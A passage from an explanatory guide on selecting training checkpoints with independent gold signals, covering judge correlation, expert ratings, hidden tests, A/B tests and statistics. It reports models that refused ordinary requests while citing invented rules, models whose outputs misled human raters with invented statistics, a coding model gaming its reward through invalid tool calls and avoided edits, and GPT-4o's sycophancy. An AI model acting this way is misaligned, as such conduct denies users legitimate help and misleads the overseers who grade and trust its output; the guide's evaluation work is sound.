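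Putting every available judge into the training grader does not solve this either. When Zhou rewarded the model for satisfying judges from all three families at once, the panel's false-accept rate rose from 41% to 73%. The share of wrong answers accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge that had no part in the reward also rose, from 56% to 85%. A company with three decent judges is probably better off keeping at least one out of training and checking that one carefully.

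### When the gold judge had taught the training judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, gives the clearest warning about graders with shared origins. Their gold judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 example answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used these scores to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen3 models as smaller judges. They then trained three other models against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge score the checkpoints on 1,000 unseen prompts.

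The first group of small judges gave a score without reasoning first. Most models trained against them eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A customer who selected checkpoints with the gold judge would have avoided the worst ones.

The second group learned to reason before scoring. The researchers first trained these judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores (*distillation*), then refined them with reinforcement learning. This time the gold judge's scores kept rising along with the training scores, slowly at first and then much faster after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps, so by the usual test these runs had gone very well.

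One model, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them and add text praising its own refusal. It did this in all of the roughly 100 examples that the researchers read. They rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times, including with rules aimed at this pattern, but the judge still gave such answers high scores.

The same model also did well on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of a baseline model. It scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The trick therefore still worked when the judge model, prompt, questions and scoring method changed. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the result does not show whether the trick would work on another developer's judge.

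To test the effect of distillation, the researchers trained two reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, using the gold judge's scores but not its reasoning. When these served as training judges, the gold judge's scores again showed the decline. Yet the smaller one, built on Qwen3-4B, agreed with the gold judge almost as well as its distilled counterpart did (85.1 versus 85.9). From agreement on a fixed set of answers, it could hardly have been predicted that only the judge trained without distillation would lead to answers the gold judge could catch.

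A training judge that has copied the gold judge's reasoning can probably also pass on its weaknesses, so a model that learns to satisfy the copy also learns to satisfy the original. When the gold judge had supplied only scores or rubrics, its evaluations still showed the decline. Distillation did not always hide the decline either, since judges that had copied a shorter form of the reasoning produced models with lower gold scores and, in the shortest case, more visible hacking. The length and quality of the reasoning therefore matter too, and the experiment cannot fully separate their effects from that of shared origin.

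A company can easily create the same situation by fine-tuning a cheap grader on a frontier model's explanations and then using that frontier model to choose the checkpoint. It should list the models used to build the training grader and choose a second grader that isn't on the list. Choosing one from a different developer isn't enough, because the situation arose here even though the training judges were Qwen models and the gold judge came from OpenAI.

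Someone should also read answers from the highest-scoring checkpoint before anyone deploys it, because any second grader can miss what the first one missed. If a strange habit appears in 5% of answers, reading 60 random ones gives about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). In the Llama run, a handful would have been enough. Casual reading is much less reliable for catching the kind of error Zhou found, in which the answers were short, tidy and wrong.

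### A test with 150 labelled answers

The company can measure these problems directly. It picks 75 questions at random and takes the answers from an early checkpoint and a late one, 150 in all. A security officer, who doesn't know which checkpoint wrote which answer, marks each one as acceptable or not. Each grader then scores the same answers, with a passing mark the company set in advance.

Suppose the officer accepts 45 of the 75 answers from step 50 and 40 of the 75 from step 200. The company is considering two judges. Judge A is a newer OpenAI model that uses the training rubric. Judge B comes from another developer and must assign its own label using the security policy before it receives the answer. All figures are invented.

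| Grader | Wrong answers accepted, step 50 | Wrong answers accepted, step 200 | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training grader | 9 of 30 (30%) | 28 of 35 (80%) | 68% → 88% |
| Judge A | 8 of 30 (27%) | 24 of 35 (69%) | 67% → 81% |
| Judge B | 6 of 30 (20%) | 8 of 35 (23%) | 61% → 57% |
| Security officer | – | – | 60% → 53% |

Judge A looks nearly as good as judge B at step 50, but by step 200 it accepts more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. Between those steps, the amount by which it overstates the share of acceptable answers rises from 7 percentage points to 28, while judge B's error rises only from 1 point to 4. Judge A would favour step 200, as the training grader does, whereas judge B ranks the checkpoints in the same order as the officer.

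The correlation comes from sorting the 35 wrong answers at step 200 by which grader accepted them. Both the training grader and judge A accepted 22. The training grader alone accepted 6, judge A alone accepted 2, and neither accepted 5. With *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for these four counts,

correlation = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

= (22 × 5 − 6 × 2) / √(28 × 7 × 24 × 11) = 98 / 227 ≈ 0.43

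For judge B, the counts are 7, 21, 1 and 6, which give a correlation of 21 / 206 ≈ 0.10. Using only the wrong answers keeps the true verdict fixed, as the definition of independence requires. The published studies computed their correlations over right and wrong answers together, so the company's figure is only roughly comparable with theirs.

The company should choose judge B, mainly because its error rate is stable. With 35 wrong answers, the 95% interval for its late false-accept rate runs from about 12% to 39%, well below judge A's 52% to 81%. Each correlation is uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction, so the difference between 0.43 and 0.10 could be due to chance. A low correlation can also be misleading when both graders accept almost every wrong answer, because their decisions then vary little.

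A rising false-accept rate doesn't necessarily mean that a checkpoint is worse. In *RLSR* (2025), a model learned to solve integrals by judging its own solutions, and it kept improving while its false-accept rate gradually rose. Training may remove the obvious mistakes first, so the remaining wrong answers are fewer and harder to spot. The company should therefore check both the false-accept rate and how much each grader overstates the total number of correct answers.

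If the model is already right 90% of the time, 150 answers will contain only about 15 wrong ones, and the company will need to label more. It shouldn't pick the extra answers from those on which the graders disagree, since that would leave out the errors they share. Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled after about 200 questions, so the company is unlikely to need thousands of labels.

The officer's labels alone aren't enough to decide which checkpoint is better, because a difference between 60% and 53% on 75 questions could easily be chance, and the company has two more checkpoints to compare. The company can use the test to choose which judge should grade all 300 questions. If the training grader's error had stayed the same at both stages, the company could have kept using that grader. If both candidate judges had failed the way judge A did, the company would have needed a signal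 that doesn't depend on a model's grade of the answer.

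## Using expert ratings and task outcomes as the gold signal

If no model judge is reliable enough, the company can ask experts to rate the answers or record what happens when customers use them. Either signal can still lead the company to choose the wrong checkpoint, especially if the training grader was trained on ratings from the same experts or on the same customer records.

### Rating checkpoints against the base model

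In a side-by-side rating, the security officer sees a question, the security policy and two answers, one from a checkpoint and one from the untrained base model. The officer picks the better answer or declares a tie. A checkpoint's *win rate* is the share of questions it wins, with a tie counting as half a win.

The officer compares every checkpoint with the same base model, so the win rates are comparable, and a rate below 50% means that the officer preferred the base model. This works less well when the base model is very weak. If two checkpoints both beat it on about 95% of questions, the officer should compare those two directly.

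In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used blind comparisons to measure AI models against professionals in 44 occupations. Experts from the relevant occupation received a work request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The researchers removed model names from the filenames, but style could still reveal which model had produced the work. For example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

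A rater may recognise a late checkpoint by its headings or length. The company can't remove these without changing what customers would receive, so it should choose a rater who has no stake in the training project and doesn't know what the training rewarded. The software should also randomise which answer appears on the left. An officer who sees the same question four times will know the policy better by the fourth, which would favour whichever checkpoint came last. Ranking the base model's answer and all four checkpoints' answers together avoids this.

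### How often experts agree

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 70.8% between pairs of experts and 65.7% between the experts and OpenAI's automatic grader, which was built on GPT-5. The grader did worse on work from capable OpenAI models. Random verdicts would agree about half the time, so the grader's agreement above chance was roughly three-quarters of the experts'.

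Physicians disagree about as much. Arora and colleagues (2025), who created HealthBench, had physicians judge whether answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed these 60,896 verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. When several physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, they split 22.5% of the time. Much of their agreement could be due to chance, because 77% of all verdicts were "met", and two physicians who said "met" at random that often would agree about 65% of the time.

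Macro-F1 partly corrects for this by scoring "met" and "not met" separately and averaging the two, so a grader can't do well by marking everything "met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians in the original study. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an evaluation of Google's AI search summaries, repeated the comparison and got 0.707. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on a set of open medical models, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698, while the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. On this task, a good model grader agrees with a physician about as well as a second physician does.

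Two graders that agree with physicians to a similar degree can still score the same model differently. *MeditronFO* compared Gemma's scores for one model with the scores OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1. Gemma's score was 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark but 6.4 points lower on the criteria shared across many conversations. A company that changes graders during a comparison could mistake a difference between the graders for a change in the model.

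Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) more recently measured agreement between physicians in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. Two physicians independently judged the same model answers and agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria. Cohen's kappa was 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then settled the disagreements in a further physician-led review.

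Replacing the raters would probably not help much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between strict and lenient physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the medical answer itself was uncertain. Before collecting ratings, the company should check that each question contains what the officer needs to answer it. This will remove only some of the disagreement, since missing information explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

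### What disagreement hides

A simple model shows how much disagreement blurs a comparison. Suppose one answer in each pair is really better, there are no ties, and each rater picks the better answer with probability *q*, independently of the other raters. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

With the GDPval experts' agreement of 0.708, *q* is about 0.82. If a checkpoint's answers are truly better on a share *w* of the questions, a single rater will report

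observed win rate = 0.5 + (2*q* − 1)(*w* − 0.5)

Here 2*q* − 1 is about 0.65, so a true win rate of 60% appears as about 56%. All differences between checkpoints shrink by 35%, and detecting them takes about 2.4 times as many comparisons as with perfect raters. If three experts rate each pair and the majority decides, the 60% win rate appears as about 58%.

The order of the checkpoints stays the same, as it does with a grader's random errors. Adding raters, like adding judges to a panel, helps less if they make the same mistakes. When experts disagree because some prefer brevity and others detail, a majority vote records the more common preference, so the company should decide which it wants before the rating starts.

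Agreement may also be lower for neighbouring checkpoints than for the published comparisons. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians rarely disagreed about clearly good or clearly bad answers, although this is partly a result of how they measured quality. Two checkpoints from the same run are likely to differ mostly on borderline answers.

### Experts who accept wrong answers

Expert ratings can mislead even when the raters agree. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. RLHF typically trains a model against a reward model that imitates human ratings. If the raters have a weakness, the reward model may copy it, and the trained model may learn to exploit it in both the reward model and the raters.

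The researchers used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. The raters didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training.

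Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models, one built from ratings of similar arguments and the other from general chat preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed two very simple tests, which imitated the checks students made in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
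| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings, so a company that chose between the two versions by human approval would have picked the trained one for no good reason. The raters weren't being lazy, since in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540). The trained reading model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent arguments, while the trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests the students thought to run.

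Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code for the reading experiment and found serious faults. The reward models never saw the passage, and the software cut it so short for the model in training that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. Because the model could not learn to answer correctly, it could earn more reward only by sounding correct. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passage and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the chat-preference reward.

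They repeated only that one setting and did not repeat the human ratings. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, it learned very little and its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the original result was also sensitive to other details. The programming experiment had milder problems, such as cuts to about a third of its prompts. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect in programming. In a reply included there, Wen and colleagues argue that such cuts are common in practice and that withholding the passage imitates raters too busy to read it.

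The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary, well-built training teaches models to mislead people. But the raters still accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers, whatever caused the models to write them. A customer can easily reproduce this fault by using a grader that can't see the source documents. The questionnaire company avoids it by giving GPT-4o the security policy.

### Giving experts a way to check

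Three minutes was too little time for the reading task. Even before training, the raters misjudged more than 40% of the answers, when guessing would have produced a 50% error rate. The benchmark's correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The company should first measure how long the officer takes to check each of a few explanations in full, then allow her at least that long for each of the others.

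Tools help raters if they add checks that the raters would not have thought of. The students could run the programs but were still misled, because some wrong programs passed all three to five tests the students wrote. The benchmark's own tests, which averaged 34 per problem, exposed the errors. A rater who could see the full test results would have had little reason to rely on her own few examples.

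For written answers, the best protection is probably to check individual claims against the source. If an explanation cites section 4.2 as evidence that customer data is encrypted in transit, the officer can check whether that section exists, covers data in transit and applies to customer data. This would catch invented evidence like that in the reading task. It works less well against selective quotation, which Wen and colleagues also observed, so the officer also has to read the text around each quotation.

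*RubricsTree* (2026) provides some indirect evidence for asking narrower questions. When a model grader for health assistants used a more detailed rubric instead of broad principles, its agreement with six health experts rose from a kappa of 0.431 to 0.787. This comparison tested a model grader, so it doesn't prove that experts themselves make fewer mistakes with narrower questions.

Careful experts can find errors that model graders miss. A clinician who audited 60 medical questions and answers for *MeditronFO* found factual errors in six, and two model judges each flagged only three of those six. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they're a good reason to have a person check facts even when a model's average agreement with physicians is high.

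The company can also test its officer much as it tested the model judges. A second officer, with no time limit, rechecks accepted answers from an early checkpoint and a late one. If the late answers contain many more mistakes, the win rates favour persuasive answers, and the company should not use them to choose a checkpoint.

### Hidden tests

A *hidden test* is an automatic check that was not part of the reward and that the model never saw. For code, it measures whether a program behaves as the test's author expected, and it usually finishes within minutes.

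A test can be so weak that wrong programs pass, or so strict that correct ones fail. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code project) may reject correct solutions, because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change. If training moves the model towards a different but equally good way of writing programs, an overly strict test will make later checkpoints look worse than they are.

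The company should write hidden tests from the specification and run them on several correct solutions before using them. It also has to keep the tests out of later training runs.

### Accepted code changes

The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes to accept, may reject code that passes every test. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compared automatic test results with maintainers' decisions in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It used AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

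To measure how consistent the maintainers were, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' test scores were still an average of 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. About half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

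Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the issue at all, despite passing the tests. The tests rarely failed a change that the maintainers would have accepted. In a small check of failed changes, this happened for only one of 27 issues.

The size of the difference also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the number of changes that maintainers would merge hardly rose. Maintainers rejected most of the extra passes for poor code quality. A customer who relied on tests to choose between two checkpoints with these results would have overestimated the improvement. METR also found signs that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but that result depended on which models it included.

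In everyday use, a merge decision can take from minutes to weeks. Acceptance also depends on the reviewer's standards and the size of the change, and a developer may repair a poor change before merging it. METR's design removed the problem of repairs, but it was less realistic in that the maintainers did not have the projects' usual automatic checks and the models could not respond to comments as a human contributor would.

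### Resolved tickets

For a customer-support model, an obvious outcome to measure is whether a ticket closes and stays closed. A ticket may close within hours, but the company has to wait days or weeks to see whether the customer comes back. Tickets also stay closed when customers give up, so a checkpoint that discourages people from replying could score well.

The mix of tickets also affects the results. If one checkpoint handles a quiet week and another handles an outage, the difference between their results will mostly reflect the outage. Randomly assigning incoming tickets to checkpoints over the same period solves this problem, but it doesn't address the problem of customers who give up.

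The questionnaire company's closest equivalent is how often customers accept a completed form without asking follow-up questions. This measure would favour a checkpoint that exaggerates the company's security, because customers are more likely to query a correct "needs review" than a wrong "yes". The wrong "yes" might be discovered only in an audit months later. The company could also count corrected answers, but it would have to wait much longer for the result.

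### Live A/B tests and the GPT-4o update

An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions of a product over the same period and compares their behaviour. Random assignment balances the users and their tasks, so any real difference in behaviour must come from the versions. The test can't show whether the behaviour reflects better answers, because users may prefer a version that is faster or that agrees with them.

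OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, and started withdrawing it on April 28. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations, which use stored sets of test prompts, generally looked good before the release. The small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these doubts but released it because users had responded positively, a decision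 it later called "the wrong call".

The user feedback in OpenAI's A/B tests was not fully independent of the training. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and the tests also used thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The test users were new, but they judged by much the same standard as the users whose ratings had supplied the reward. This resembles testing a model on new questions with the training grader. If users in general give flattery a thumbs-up, testing with new users will not reveal the problem.

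This explanation has limits because it isn't clear how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the A/B test results. The ratings were one of several reward signals, and OpenAI did not publish the results. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. The offline evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases missed the problem because none of them specifically measured sycophancy. They could have missed it even if they had been completely independent of the reward.

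The expert testers were the only ones to notice anything before the release. Nobody had trained the model on their impressions, and they were free to comment on things no one had thought to measure. One case can't show how often such impressions are right, and a company that stopped every release over a vague doubt would release few models. A reasonable response is to investigate before deciding, for example by having people compare the new and old models' answers to emotional or one-sided prompts. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over qualitative concerns even when the A/B results look good.

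### When user behaviour is the reward

Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses its customers' behaviour to train its coding model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects users' responses to the current checkpoint, converts them into rewards and trains a new checkpoint. It then runs offline tests, including its own CursorBench, and deploys the new checkpoint only if they show no significant regressions.

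Cursor also measured improvements to Composer 1.5 with A/B tests. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Response times fell by 10.3%, so some users may have been happier simply because they waited less. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. They say part of the reward comes from the model's edits, so the share of edits that survive is probably not independent of the reward.

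Composer learned at least two ways to exploit its reward. Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a file reader, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward.

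The share of surviving edits might not have revealed that second problem, and could even have made it look like progress. If a model makes only the safest edits, more of them will survive, but users will get less help. A company that uses a rate as its gold signal should therefore also count how often the model attempts the task.

In an earlier result from Cursor, a new version of Tab, its code-completion model, made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and users had the same number of opportunities, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. Someone looking only at the acceptance rate would have expected a far larger increase in useful suggestions. The new version may still have been much better, because it interrupted people less often.

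Cursor can collect new behavioural data for Tab in 1.5 to 2 hours because it has many users. A company that completes a few dozen questionnaires a month would wait a long time for a clear result from an A/B test. It would learn more if its security officer compared stored answers, which would also avoid sending customers a bad checkpoint's answers.

### Which signal suits which task

A company might combine these signals, for example by using hidden tests to rule out broken checkpoints and then asking experts to compare the rest. The waiting times are approximate.

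| Task | Gold signal | Time to a result | Main thing to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code or calculations with a clear specification | Hidden tests | Minutes to hours | Tests that reject valid solutions or accept wrong ones |
| Code for a maintained project | Hidden tests, then blind review by maintainers | Days | Differences in reviewers' standards |
| Medical, legal or security answers | Blind comparison by experts who have the sources | Days | Persuasive errors and missing context |
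| Customer support | Tickets that stay closed, with random assignment | Weeks | Customers who give up |
| Coding assistants and other heavily used tools | A/B test of behaviour that was not the reward | Hours to weeks | Changes in speed or in how often the model attempts the task |
| Personal advice and general conversation | Expert testing, then a limited release | Days to weeks | Users who reward flattery |

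## Comparing the checkpoints and choosing one

Even after saving the answers and choosing a gold signal, the company can pick the wrong checkpoint through chance or wishful thinking. A lead of a few hundredths may be luck, and anyone who has seen the scores can usually find a subset of questions on which their preferred checkpoint scores highest. Setting the procedure in advance guards against both.

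### The procedure in order

1. Choose the questions, the gold signal and the decision rule, and write them down before anyone sees a gold score. The questionnaire company sets aside 600 questions that the model did not train on: 300 for choosing a checkpoint and 300 for confirming the choice.
2. List the candidates, including the untrained base model and at least one early checkpoint, since quality may peak early or never rise.
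3. Generate every candidate's answers with the settings that customers will get, including the same instructions, reasoning effort, length limit and temperature.
4. Remove anything that identifies the checkpoint and shuffle the answers.
5. Score all the answers to the 300 selection questions with the gold signal.
6. Compare the candidates question by question and apply the decision rule.
7. Score the winner and the base model on the 300 confirmation questions, and compare them once.

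Customers often ask the same question in different words. The company should keep all versions of a question in the same set, because a confirmation question that only rephrases a selection question isn't new.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to make repeated runs agree. Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary. Suppose one checkpoint answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and another 95% of the time. At temperature zero, each always gives its more likely answer, so both score 100%, and the scores no longer show a difference that customers would notice.

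### How many questions it takes

All candidates answer the same questions, so the company can subtract one candidate's gold score from another's on each question and average the differences. The standard error of that average is

standard error = *s* / √*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of questions. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. If *s* is 0.30 and *n* is 300, the standard error is 0.30 / 17.3 ≈ 0.017, and the interval is about ±0.034. Step 100's lead of 0.05 over step 150 in the questionnaire run would therefore have an interval from 0.016 to 0.084.

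Comparing the candidates question by question helps because a hard question lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect. Suppose each candidate's scores have a standard deviation of 0.35 and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.63, which gives the same *s* of 0.30. If the company compared only the two averages, as though they came from different questions, the interval would be ±0.056, and the lead of 0.05 could be due to chance.

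When answers are either right or wrong, *s*² is roughly the share of questions on which exactly one of the two candidates is right, so an *s* of 0.30 means they differ on about 9% of questions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that scored best. Their values of *s*² ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2, so *s* ranged from about 0.17 to 0.45. The company can estimate its own *s* from the 75 questions it used to test its judges.

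To plan the number of questions, the company also needs *δ*, the smallest difference it wants to detect. Miller's formula, in its simplest form, is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *δ*²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the candidates are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the *power*, of detecting a true difference of *δ*. These are the approximate numbers of questions needed:

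| Difference to detect | *s* = 0.17 | *s* = 0.30 | *s* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 70 | 160 |
| 0.05 | 90 | **280** | 640 |
| 0.02 | 570 | **1,760** | 3,970 |

The company's 300 questions are enough to detect a difference of 0.05 but far too few to detect one of 0.02. If two checkpoints differ by only 0.02, the company should treat them as tied and choose on other grounds.

Sampling several answers to each question also reduces the noise, but only the part that comes from variation in the model's answers to the same question. Miller splits *s*² into variation between questions and variation between repeated answers, and divides the second part by the number of answers per question. Suppose 0.03 of the company's 0.09 comes from the questions and 0.03 from the varying answers of each of the two checkpoints. With four answers per question, *s*² falls to 0.03 + 0.06/4 = 0.045, and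 detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 140 questions instead of 280. But each checkpoint must then produce 560 answers instead of 280, so this makes sense only when questions are harder to get than grades.

### What counts as one observation

The formula assumes the questions are independent. If the 300 questions include ten versions of the question about encryption in transit, a checkpoint that handles the topic badly loses on all ten, and the formula gives a standard error that is too small. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error of a model's score was about three times the one that assumes independence.

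To correct for this, the company subtracts the average difference from each question's difference, adds up the results within each group of related questions and squares each group's total. It then adds up those squares, takes the square root and divides by *n* to get the standard error.

Votes from several judges on the same answer aren't independent observations either. Hossain and colleagues gave one sample of 100 questions to their ten judges. The difference was statistically significant when they counted all 1,000 votes separately, but not when they counted each question once. This happened in up to 28% of their comparisons. A company using a panel should average its votes on each answer before computing *s*.

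Comparing many pairs of checkpoints also produces false alarms. Four candidates make six pairs, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing each pair at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of pairs, reduced this to 4%. In a comparison of six real models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it. The Python library *evalci* (2026) automates the sample-size calculation and a less strict correction called Holm's method.

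### Why the winner looks better than it is

The checkpoint with the highest score is usually good, but random error has usually raised its score too. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true gold score of 0.60, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.017. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the winner's measured score averages about 0.626, which is 0.026 above its true score, even though it is no better than the other nine.

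In practice, the checkpoints' errors are partly shared because all ten answer the same questions. An easy set of questions raises every score and doesn't affect which checkpoint wins. If 0.017 is the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints, as in the earlier calculation, the unshared part of each checkpoint's error is about 0.017 / √2 ≈ 0.012, and the bias from picking the winner falls to about 0.019. The bias is even smaller when one checkpoint is clearly the best, because luck then rarely decides which one wins.

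Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues measured this effect on public leaderboards in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, they estimated that the leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high, which is more than the gain in seven of the 13 new records set in 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimated that the top score was between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high.

The bias can be much larger when the question set is small and the search is long. Hu and Tang's loops tried four new instructions per round for up to 20 rounds, always on the same questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on unused questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

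Fresh questions remove this bias because a checkpoint's luck on one set is independent of its luck on another. In the example with ten equal checkpoints, the winner's average score on new questions is 0.60. The new score still has random error, so the confirmation set can't be tiny. Hu and Tang rescored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions. This removed the average bias, but a typical estimate of the improvement was still off by about 6 points.

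A confirmation set gives an unbiased estimate of the gain, but it doesn't help find a better checkpoint. Hu and Tang's loops that used half of a 16-question set to choose and the other half to confirm ended 1.6 points lower than loops that took the highest scorer on all 16, though the difference could be due to chance. A company with very few questions may therefore do better to use them all to choose a checkpoint and correct the winning score afterwards.

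To estimate the bias in the winner's score, Xu and colleagues repeatedly draw a smaller random sample of the tasks, find the winner in that sample and measure how much higher it scores there than on the full set. They then average these differences and scale for sample size. When they chose the winner on half of the tasks and checked it on the other half, correcting for this bias reduced the error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

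Another option is to split the same questions many times, each time choosing a checkpoint on one part and scoring it on the other. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fixes the list of candidates before doing this and averages the results. That average estimates how well the selection method performs, which isn't quite the same as the quality of the checkpoint the company will deploy.

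None of these methods corrects errors in the gold signal. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts treatment outcomes accurately overall but is based on the wrong relationship between treatment and outcome. The treatment chosen using this model has no benefit, even though the data were split properly. Similarly, if the gold judge rewards irrelevant citations, it will reward them on the confirmation questions too.

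### Choosing a decision rule

The simplest rule is to choose the checkpoint with the highest gold score. Despite the winner's bias, that checkpoint is the best guess if the gold signal is sound and all candidates answered the same questions.

A more cautious rule is to choose the earliest checkpoint whose gold score is within one standard error of the best score. If step 50 had scored 0.65 and step 100 had scored 0.66, with a standard error of 0.017, the company would deploy step 50. The table shows how often each rule picks the earlier of two checkpoints, assuming normally distributed errors.

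| True quality of the later checkpoint | Highest score | Within one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Better by 0.017 | 16% | 50% |
| Equal | 50% | 84% |
| Worse by 0.017 | 84% | 98% |

The cautious rule passes over a slightly better later checkpoint half the time, so it loses a little quality whenever training is going well. But it protects against errors in the gold signal that grow during training, which would make later checkpoints look better than they are. This protection is most useful when the gold signal is another model judge, and least useful when it is a reliable hidden test.

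Either rule can include limits on faults that an average score may hide. A clearer writing style can raise the gold score enough to offset a few false statements about security, yet the company could lose a customer over one false statement. The company could therefore reject any checkpoint that gives overly long answers, makes too many false claims or declines to answer too often. For the questionnaire model, declining means answering "needs review" when the policy settles the question.

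Checking a limit on a rare fault takes many answers. If 300 independent answers contain no false claims, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, since a model with that rate would produce 300 clean answers about 5% of the time. There should also be only a few limits, because a long list will rule out good checkpoints by chance.

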